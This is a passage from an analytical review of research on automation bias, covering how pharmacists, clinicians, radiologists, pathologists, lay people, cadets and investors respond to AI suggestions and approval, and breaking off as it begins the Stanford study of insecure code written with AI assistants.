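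*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 30 American pharmacists compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference image and decided whether the bottle contained the right drug. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI that displayed a green tick or a red cross for the pills' imprint, color, shape and score line. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of the AI's confidence. Webcam eye tracking showed that the pharmacists looked at the photograph of the pills an average of 4.4 times per bottle without AI, 4.3 times with the ticks and crosses alone, and 5.1 times with the chart as well. These averages include bottles that the AI advised rejecting, but it recommended accepting 62 of every 100, so a large drop in checking after approval would probably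 have shown up in them.

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, report the decisions from the same trial. Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of wrongly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, they rejected 76.7% with the ticks alone and 83.3% with the chart. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so the two percentages for wrong approvals are each based on just 30 decisions, and the differences mean little.

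The eye-tracking result is consistent with the idea that people keep checking when it takes little effort. The pharmacists had both images in front of them and typically needed only a second or two to compare them, while the students had to open a page and read it. But the pharmacists were experts, so the trial can't show whether an easy check would protect novices from the effect of approval.

The largest field studies come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree. AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI language model, reviews their notes, diagnoses and prescriptions each time they finish one of these fields and move on. It displays a green tick if it finds no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones, which the clinician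 must acknowledge before continuing. Unlike silence, the tick confirms that the tool is running, but it can appear both when the work is sound and when the tool has missed a fault.

Its meaning also depends on where the designers set the threshold for a warning. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that early versions gave red alerts too often for gaps in patients' histories, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Otherwise, clinicians might have started to ignore the alerts. But the change also means that a less complete history can pass without a red alert.

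Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. During the study, the share of visits that initially received a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were getting more right before the tool intervened. We would not expect this drop if they had simply left the checking to the AI, though part of it may reflect clinicians learning what to write to avoid an alert. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

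*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts more often judged treatment plans appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure, which occurred in about 2% of patients in both groups, and no clear change in the correct use of antibiotics.

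The clinical officers deferred less to the tool's warnings than the students did. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases and rejected it entirely in 23%. This review did not cover the green ticks, however, and people who often reject an AI's objections might still accept its approval. Both studies mainly measured quality of care and patients' health, not how often clinicians consulted a guideline or a colleague, and care can improve even if clinicians check less. In the student experiment, correct software cut the share of time spent reading the reference by nearly half, and students still made far fewer dangerous orders.

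## Reading medical images: beginners, specialists and AI suggestions

In the prescribing experiment, medical students could check the software by opening a drug reference. A doctor reading a scan usually has no such reference, but can check independently by judging the image on its own evidence, asking a colleague or ordering another test. Most studies of AI in medical imaging record only the doctor's final judgement, so they show how often people accept wrong suggestions but seldom whether anyone sought a further check.

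These studies are useful mainly because they compare beginners with specialists on the same task. Under the cost rule from the treasurer example, specialists should keep checking in some cases where beginners stop, so we expect beginners to accept more wrong suggestions.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

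When the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced radiologists 81.3%, and very experienced radiologists 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience clearly helped, but moderately experienced radiologists did little better than beginners, and even the very experienced misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

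Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no baseline for reading without one. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If beginners working alone would have rated 50% of mammograms correctly, for example, about half of the gap would be due to wrong suggestions.

The AI was also fictitious. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that it made 12 errors in 40 cases, far more than systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. Such frequent errors could make the results look better or worse than they would be in practice. Radiologists who noticed some of the errors may have become more cautious, as the AutoCAMS students did after an early failure, so they might follow a real system's rare errors more readily. But rare errors also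 do less damage overall. At the rates in the experiment, beginners would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and very experienced radiologists about 71%. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the figures would be about 77% and 80% if people reacted in the same way.

Beginners also showed significantly more bias than the other two groups when the AI suggested that a mammogram was more suspicious than it was. That kind of suggestion is an objection rather than approval, and a radiologist who accepts it will probably order more tests.

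*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% unremarkable with AI and 63.3% without it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. Unlike the mammogram experiment, this study included readings without AI for comparison, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

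Experience made less difference in a larger study of ear infections. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians. The participants diagnosed each ear as normal, acutely infected or containing fluid without an acute infection. They then diagnosed them again with suggestions from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about three of the photographs. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

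On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among students and from 56% to 36% among physicians with at least 11 years of experience. The physicians lost 20 percentage points, slightly more than the students, although Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. The students lost a larger share of their correct answers (about half, compared with just over a third), so which group deferred more depends on the measure. With an AI that was right about 56% of the time, both groups would be as accurate as they were without it, if they responded to its suggestions as they did here.

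These three photographs were also harder than the others. Without AI, participants diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the rest. People may defer more when they are unsure, so the results might overstate how often they would follow an obvious error.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, used written records instead of images. Twenty-one clinicians, ten of them still in training, each read four children's records and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, an AI tool underlined relevant behaviors and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, the trainees decided correctly in none of four cases, and the fully trained clinicians in four of six. When the suggestion was correct, the trainees did slightly better than the trained clinicians (11 of 16 compared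 with 9 of 16).

The table shows the share of correct judgements in each study or, for the brain scans, the share that readers rated unremarkable:

| Task | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Correct suggestion → wrong suggestion | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Looking for brain aneurysms | No AI → false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
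| Diagnosing eardrums | No AI → wrong suggestion | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% |
| Deciding on autism referrals | Correct suggestion → wrong suggestion | 69% → 0% | 56% → 67% |

Specialists did better than beginners in every row when the AI was wrong, but not always because beginners deferred more. In the eardrum study, the most experienced physicians led the students by 21 points without AI and by 19 points with wrong suggestions, so their advantage came from knowing more to begin with. Experience seems to protect people most in the aneurysm and autism studies, which are also the two smallest. Inexperience probably does increase deference, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and much of the evidence concerns false alarms.

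### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

When the AI fails to mark a cancer, the reader has nothing to disagree with, as they would with a wrong suggestion. This was already a concern with earlier mammography software, known as computer-aided detection, which also marked suspicious areas. Readers who relied on the marks might have looked less carefully everywhere else.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this with a commercial AI system and ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years of experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and the same cases six weeks later with AI, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, among them 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

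As with the missing medication alerts, the absence of a warning from the AI seems to have reassured people. This result also comes closer to measuring checking than most in this field, because readers mark an area when they want to recall the woman for further tests. A reader who marks nothing has decided against an independent check. However, these readers were specialists, and they may have skipped the recall because they saw nothing suspicious rather than because they thought a check was unnecessary.

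Another possible explanation is that the readers became less inclined to recall anyone, either because they had AI or because they were reading the cases for the second time. They also recalled fewer healthy women in the second round, even when the AI had raised a false alarm. In those cases, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would help separate these explanations.

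Low suspicion scores may have reassured the readers too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report on the study, describes a woman with a normal mammogram whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they read without AI. The AI marked three areas on the mammogram but scored them only 10% to 35%, and only two readers then wanted to recall her. If the low scores explain the change, readers treated marks meant as warnings as a form of approval, which in this case benefited the woman.

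The eye tracking suggests that readers kept looking when they had AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%, but the share of cancers they found fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked at a cancer without noticing it, as some AutoCAMS students did with contradictory readings, or noticed it but judged it harmless. Fixation rates can't distinguish between these possibilities.

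AI can also direct attention to the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports an eye-tracking study of 12 breast radiologists reading mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. With AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). This helps when the AI marks the right areas, but it could leave less attention for a cancer the AI has missed.

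Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often each happens, which can't be learned from test sets full of errors. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If relying on AI had made radiologists overlook many more cancers, we would expect more to surface before the next screening, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

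### When the AI agrees with a mistake

The clearest case of AI approval is when the AI agrees with a judgement that a person has already made. It is harmful when that judgement is wrong, which is called false confirmation. The term comes from a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that almost none of those physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, and that such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

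The physicians had made those errors before they saw the AI's advice, so the harm is that they lost a chance to correct them. The size of that harm depends on how many would have changed their minds if they had seen no advice, which can't be measured by counting uncorrected errors.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation among 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system, highly accurate on about half of the images, that made substantial errors on the others.

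The first analysis covered cases in which the AI's estimate and both of the participant's estimates were wrong in the same direction. For every additional percentage point between the AI's estimate and the participant's original one, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. So people ended up closer to the AI's estimate when their original estimate was already close to it.

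This would happen even if agreement had no special effect. Suppose a person always moves a fixed share *w* of the way towards the AI:

final estimate = own estimate + w × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

The remaining distance from the AI's estimate is then (1 − w) times the original distance. Someone who always moved 39% of the way would produce the 0.61 figure, however close that estimate was to their own.

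Rosbach and colleagues recognized this problem and tested whether people gave the AI's estimate more weight when it agreed with their own. When the two estimates were within 15 percentage points of each other, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the participant's had 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the AI's and 0.47 for the participant's. Participants were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs, averaging 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

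These results fit false confirmation, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. When two estimates are nearly the same, it is hard to tell which one the final answer follows. The researchers also kept the close cases only if the person and the AI had erred in the same direction, but did not filter the distant cases this way. And some images may have been easier to judge, which would make people more confident and bring their estimates closer to the AI's.

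The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen false confirmation, but the figure of 0.61 for all images was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They interpret this as weaker confirmation bias, perhaps because people in a hurry accept the AI's answer whether or not it agrees with them. A simpler explanation could be that people relied more on the AI in general, since under the formula 0.65 corresponds to moving 35% of the way to the AI's answer and 0.56 to moving 44%. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, did rise from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that hurried people rely more on AI, but it doesn't show that false confirmation became less common.

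*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) appears to analyse the same experiment, so its results are not independent evidence. It found that AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the AI didn't help people decide whether tumor cells made up at least 25% of a sample, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. Participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and making 38 new ones.

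The 38 new mistakes are about 7% of all 560 decisions, and the researchers report this figure as the rate of automation bias. The 560 include many decisions in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. Participants must therefore have given in to the AI more than 7% of the time when it wrongly contradicted a correct judgement.

Participants with more experience relied less on the AI. The difference between the least and most experienced groups was about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1, although only two people had under five years of experience. This measure combines reliance on good and bad advice, so it doesn't show that the specialists were better at telling good advice from bad.

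In the ear-infection study, three photographs came with wrong AI suggestions. Participants misdiagnosed these photographs 455 times before seeing the suggestion, and in 411 of those cases (90%) their diagnosis was still wrong afterwards. The AI's mistake was not necessarily the same as theirs. Nobody diagnosed the photographs twice without AI, so we don't know how many of these mistakes participants would have corrected on their own.

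AI can also reassure people without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The researchers suggest that this may be "passive reassurance". The study did not measure whether the reassured residents then checked less.

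### Did anyone look elsewhere?

In practice, doctors can often make an independent check that an experiment leaves out. A doctor who is unsure about an eardrum can test how well it moves, which helps to reveal fluid behind it. Hedman and colleagues showed participants only photographs, each for 30 seconds. Their study shows whether people believed the AI, but not whether believing it would have led them to skip the movement test.

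In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomized trial of ChatGPT's advice with 44 physicians from Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional medical resources or both. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

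The group with faulty advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although doing so was optional. The trial shows that training and access to other sources did not prevent the harm. It doesn't show that AI reduced the use of those sources, because both groups had AI and the main outcomes were diagnostic scores. It also doesn't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group.

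People may also defer to advice in general, rather than to AI in particular. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

In the autism study, Leroy and colleagues took the unusual step of asking clinicians whether they had used outside sources. The clinicians had done so for only eight of 84 decisions, consulting diagnostic criteria, a medical reference, Google and, in some cases, ChatGPT. Leroy and colleagues did not report separate figures for decisions made with and without their AI tool, so the result does not show whether AI made lookups rarer. They had also told participants in the instructions that they did not need outside sources.

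Clinicians who referred a child were seeking an expert check. For one autistic child, the tool wrongly suggested that the child did not have autism. Two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion correctly referred the child, compared with three of the six who read the record without it. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the record stating that the child had autism, but clinicians in both groups often overlooked or discounted it. A difference of one referral is far too small to show that the tool's approval discouraged clinicians from referring.

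## Lay people and chatbot answers

The clinicians in the imaging studies had some training they could use to judge the AI's suggestion. A lay person who asks a chatbot about a rash or a savings plan may have only a guess, which makes the AI's help more useful and its mistakes harder to spot. The person can accept the answer, look for another source, or admit to not knowing. Recent experiments show a good deal about when people accept an answer or admit they don't know, but much less about when they look for another source.

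### Film questions that the AI gets wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five online experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer by leaving a question blank or writing "I don't know", but a hesitant guess, such as "green?", counted as an answer.

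About half of the participants could also get an answer from an AI. The researchers asked about details that people rarely describe online, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers the AI had given earlier. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and those with it declined 3%.

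The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows what happened to every 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Without AI: declined / correct / wrong | With AI: declined / correct / wrong |
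|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment explained once | No | 17 / 28 / 55 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| | Yes | 21 / 33 / 46 | 2 / 17 / 81 |
| AI on request, reminder of payment at every question | No | 32 / 28 / 40 | 2 / 11 / 87 |
| | Yes | 41 / 27 / 32 | 8 / 16 / 76 |
| AI answer shown automatically, reminder at every question | No | 35 / 27 / 38 | 1 / 7 / 92 |
| | Yes | 39 / 27 / 34 | 7 / 14 / 79 |

In the unpaid groups, the AI raised the number of wrong answers by 34 to 54 per 100 questions. Many of these extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", but in each experiment more than a third replaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given. The effect was similar whether people asked for the AI's answer or found it already on the screen.

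People also became much more confident with AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 on average without AI and 76 with it. If we read the scale as a percentage chance of being right, the rating without AI was close to the actual accuracy of 28%, while the rating with AI was far above the actual accuracy of 10%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, people's reliance on it can't have been sensible delegation. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe beforehand. Participants never saw the model's name, and when the researchers put the same questions to several leading models, the models were often right on all but the hardest questions. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right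 was above 50%. A participant who expected the AI to perform like a leading model therefore had a good reason to answer. The experiments show that people say "I don't know" less often when an answer is available, and that this does harm when the answer is wrong. They don't show that people trusted the AI more than they had reason to, and they didn't test an AI that is usually right.

### What payment changed

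Payment made people somewhat less dependent on the AI. When they had to request its answers, they did so for 4.9 of the six questions with payment and 5.4 without it. With constant reminders, they did so for 4.5 and 5.3 questions, respectively. Payment also led them to give more correct answers, and in the two experiments with reminders, to decline about six more questions in every 100.

Most of the harm remained despite the improvement. The average paid participant who could request AI and saw constant reminders would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without AI. The basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence.

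The researchers predicted that payment would encourage "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Payment changed the share of declined questions by a similar number of percentage points with and without AI, even though the shortfall in declined questions was much larger with AI.

It is less clear how the paid participants got more answers right. They might have looked up the films elsewhere, which the experiments didn't record. But payment gave people without AI at least as much reason to search, and it didn't raise their share of correct answers in the two experiments with reminders. It seems more likely that payment led people to trust their own memory over the AI. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, they couldn't improve by asking for it less often, so they must have overridden it more. This explanation fits the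 experiment without reminders less well, because payment raised correct answers there from 28% to 33% even among people without AI.

In the rule from the treasurer example, payment raises L, the loss that a person avoids by finding an error in time. Here L was very small, because replacing a wrong answer with a correct one earned only 20 cents, a small reward for searching through stills from an Italian animated film. A small effect on checking would therefore be weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake could wipe out their savings or harm their health. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether larger sums, or a risk to someone's reputation, would have a larger effect.

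### Why "I don't know" is not a check

Declining to answer is related to checking because people often look something up when they notice they don't know it. Someone who can't remember the color of a uniform may look for a picture of it. If a chatbot supplies a color first, that person seems to have the answer already and no longer has a reason to look. AI could plausibly reduce independent verification in this way, and the rise in confidence is consistent with this explanation.

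The share of declined questions could fall even as checking increased, because people can look up an answer and then give it with good reason, or admit ignorance without checking anything. Many participants probably did the latter, since leaving a blank was the quickest way through a survey that paid 30 pence. Participants with AI were also seeking information when they consulted it, which they did for most of the questions. If they skipped anything, it was checking the AI's answers against a second source.

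The experiments also tested advice rather than approval in the strict sense. Most participants had no answer before the AI gave them one, unlike someone who asks a chatbot to confirm a guess.

Outside help made people overconfident before chatbots existed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. They suspect that a chatbot is riskier than a search engine because it gives one decisive answer, while a page of results might reveal a disagreement. This is reasonable, but testing it would require recording which sources people open after reading each kind of answer.

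### When the AI agrees with a first guess

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested agreement directly. Their 81 participants, most under 35, each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms in everyday German. After each one, they chose the most likely of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave reasons, and the participants chose again.

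The researchers had written a recommendation for every option in advance. In half of each person's cases, the voice agreed with their first choice, whatever it was, and in the other half it recommended a different option. The voice sounded human in some cases and machine-like in others, but this had no detectable effect on people's choices, confidence or speed.

| After the first choice, the AI... | Changed their diagnosis | Average change in confidence (1–7 scale) | Average time to final choice |
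|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1.2% | +0.96 | 2.7 seconds |
| Disagreed | 45.7% | −0.09 | 6.0 seconds |

Decision time is the most useful figure here because it was measured only after the recommendation had finished and the participant had moved on to the choices. People who had just heard the AI agree with them made their final choice in less than half the time, evidently without thinking much more about the symptoms.

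This result could equally mean that approval shortens deliberation or that an objection prolongs it. The experiment had no condition in which the AI stayed silent, so we don't know how long people would have taken to reconsider on their own. Disagreement also gives people more to do, since they have to weigh a new diagnosis against their old one. Participants had nowhere to look for more information, so even the slower decisions don't count as independent checks.

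Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the lopsided change in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after a disagreement as they gained after an agreement. That doesn't follow, because participants switched diagnoses after nearly half of the disagreements, and in those cases their second confidence rating was for the new diagnosis.

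A worked example shows how this can happen without any bias. Suppose someone gives their first choice a 60% chance of being right and the other two diagnoses 20% each. They believe that the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI agrees with them, the chance that they are right becomes:

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 0.42 / 0.48 ≈ 88%

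If the AI names one of the other diagnoses, the chance that the AI is right becomes:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 0.14 / 0.26 ≈ 54%

This person should switch. Their confidence in their final choice rises by 28 percentage points after an agreement and falls by only 6 after a disagreement, even though they treated both kinds of evidence the same way.

The researchers also analyzed separately the cases in which people kept their first choice, and found much the same gap between agreement and disagreement. After a disagreement, people lost an average of 0.36 points of confidence when they kept their diagnosis and gained 0.24 points when they switched. Those who keep their diagnosis were probably surer at the start or trusted the AI less, so we would expect them to lose little confidence. Some confirmation bias may well remain, but the experiment can't separate it from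 sensible updating. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a similar pattern among 440 people, with confidence falling further among those who rejected the AI's conflicting advice.

Even a justified rise in confidence makes checking less attractive. In the worked example, the AI's agreement cuts the perceived chance of a mistake from 40% to about 12%, and the value of checking falls in proportion. The researchers didn't score whether the diagnoses were correct, so their results can't show how often the AI reinforced an error, as another AI may have done for the pathologists who shared its mistake. For people judging their own symptoms, the most serious error would be wrongly agreeing with the AI that they don't need to see a doctor.

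A fairly small change would turn this into an experiment on verification. The researchers could add a button for asking a pharmacist before the final choice, and cases in which the AI offers no opinion. Comparing how often people use the button after the AI agrees, disagrees or offers no opinion would show whether approval discourages people from seeking a second opinion or objections encourage it.

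### West Point cadets and the public

Lay people differ in how readily they accept wrong advice, and training in the subject may not be the only factor. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, and did five practice rounds.

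Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The main comparison covers only the AI's recommendations in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves.

| Outcome | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
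| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows both show how often people followed wrong advice. The percentages in the first row are lower because their totals also include rounds in which the AI was right. On either measure, the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets.

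Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as unwarranted rejection of AI advice, and conclude that it was far more common than following wrong advice and about equally common in both groups. This is doubtful, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so we would expect about 1,560 rounds with AI advice among the public if none were left out. The analysis includes 1,592. If the AI was right in about half of these rounds, the public would have "rejected" some 90% of its correct recommendations. Many of these people had presumably already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. The true rates of rejection must be lower, and they could differ between the groups.

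The gap in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. However, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and most of the nine countries had no matching group of cadets. The researchers think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it.

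When the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often as when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The cadets' response fits the cost rule, since approval should lower the perceived chance of a mistake more when it comes from a well-tested system. But the study recorded only whether people switched answers, so it doesn't show whether the cadets looked at the aircraft more carefully before deciding.

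### Distrust that doesn't change behavior

Compared with the public, the cadets worried more about AI's dangers and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. This scepticism may not have protected them, because in the analysis by Kahn and colleagues, a person's attitude to AI didn't predict whether they followed its wrong advice.

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested whether people's stated preference for human or AI advice matches the advice they follow, in three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), reports that participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most preferred a human. They then made investment decisions with real money. After each preliminary decision, they received advice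 from a randomly assigned human or AI and could change the amount they had invested.

The AI's advice moved people's investments about as much as the human's did, despite their stated preference. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's advice once they had it. The researchers suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful.

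Participants had many chances to ignore the advice, at least in the early versions of this research. A conference poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two investment experiments, one with 138 people making decisions over 32 rounds and the other with 578 people over 26. Momentary inattention is unlikely to explain an effect that appears across so many decisions.

The researchers measured how far people changed their investments but didn't assess whether the advice was good, so the result is about influence rather than error or checking. The experiments do undermine the assumption that scepticism about AI protects people from its influence. Kappes points out that younger people use AI more than older people do, despite viewing it more negatively.

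Attitudes do seem to matter in some tasks. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse when their guidance came from an AI, but not when it came from a human. One possible reason this conflicts with the investment experiments is that a face gives people little to reason about, so they depend more on their general opinion of the adviser, whereas an investor can judge the recommendation itself.

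People might discount advice more when they have a specific reason to distrust it than when they have a general dislike of its source. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two fictional index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

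For some participants, the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosed that the bank could profit from their choice. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), where the researchers work, this did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. The disclosure gave people a good reason to compare the funds for themselves. But the choice of fund alone doesn't show whether those who chose badly skipped that comparison, or found the better fund and let the chatbot talk them out of it.

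## The Stanford study of AI assistants and insecure code

Insecure code is harder to recognize than the worse of the two index funds, which anyone could identify by comparing them. The code often does exactly what its author wanted, so a student can ask an AI for a program, run it and watch it work without learning that it would also let a stranger delete a database.

Much of the debate about whether AI makes such mistakes more common began with a Stanford University experiment, which Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) described in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They posted the paper in November 2022 and published a revised version in 2023 with some different figures, including a change to one that people often quote.

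The study's assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives two shutdown dates for it, March 2023 and January 2024. Codex sometimes produced JavaScript when people wanted C, a different programming language. Current assistants are far more capable, so Codex's error rates are a poor guide to theirs, but people may still treat code they can't fully judge in much the same way.

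Codex supplied code without a security assessment, so the experiment tested advice rather than explicit approval. But people can easily assume a program has been approved if it looks finished and comes without a warning.

### Five tasks, with and without the assistant

Of the 47 participants, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. All of them could program at least a little, which the researchers checked by first asking them to work out what a short piece of code would do. But 33 of the 47 had never taken a class in computer security. Most participants could therefore tell whether a program worked but had little training in judging whether it was safe, so they were non-experts in security though not in programming.

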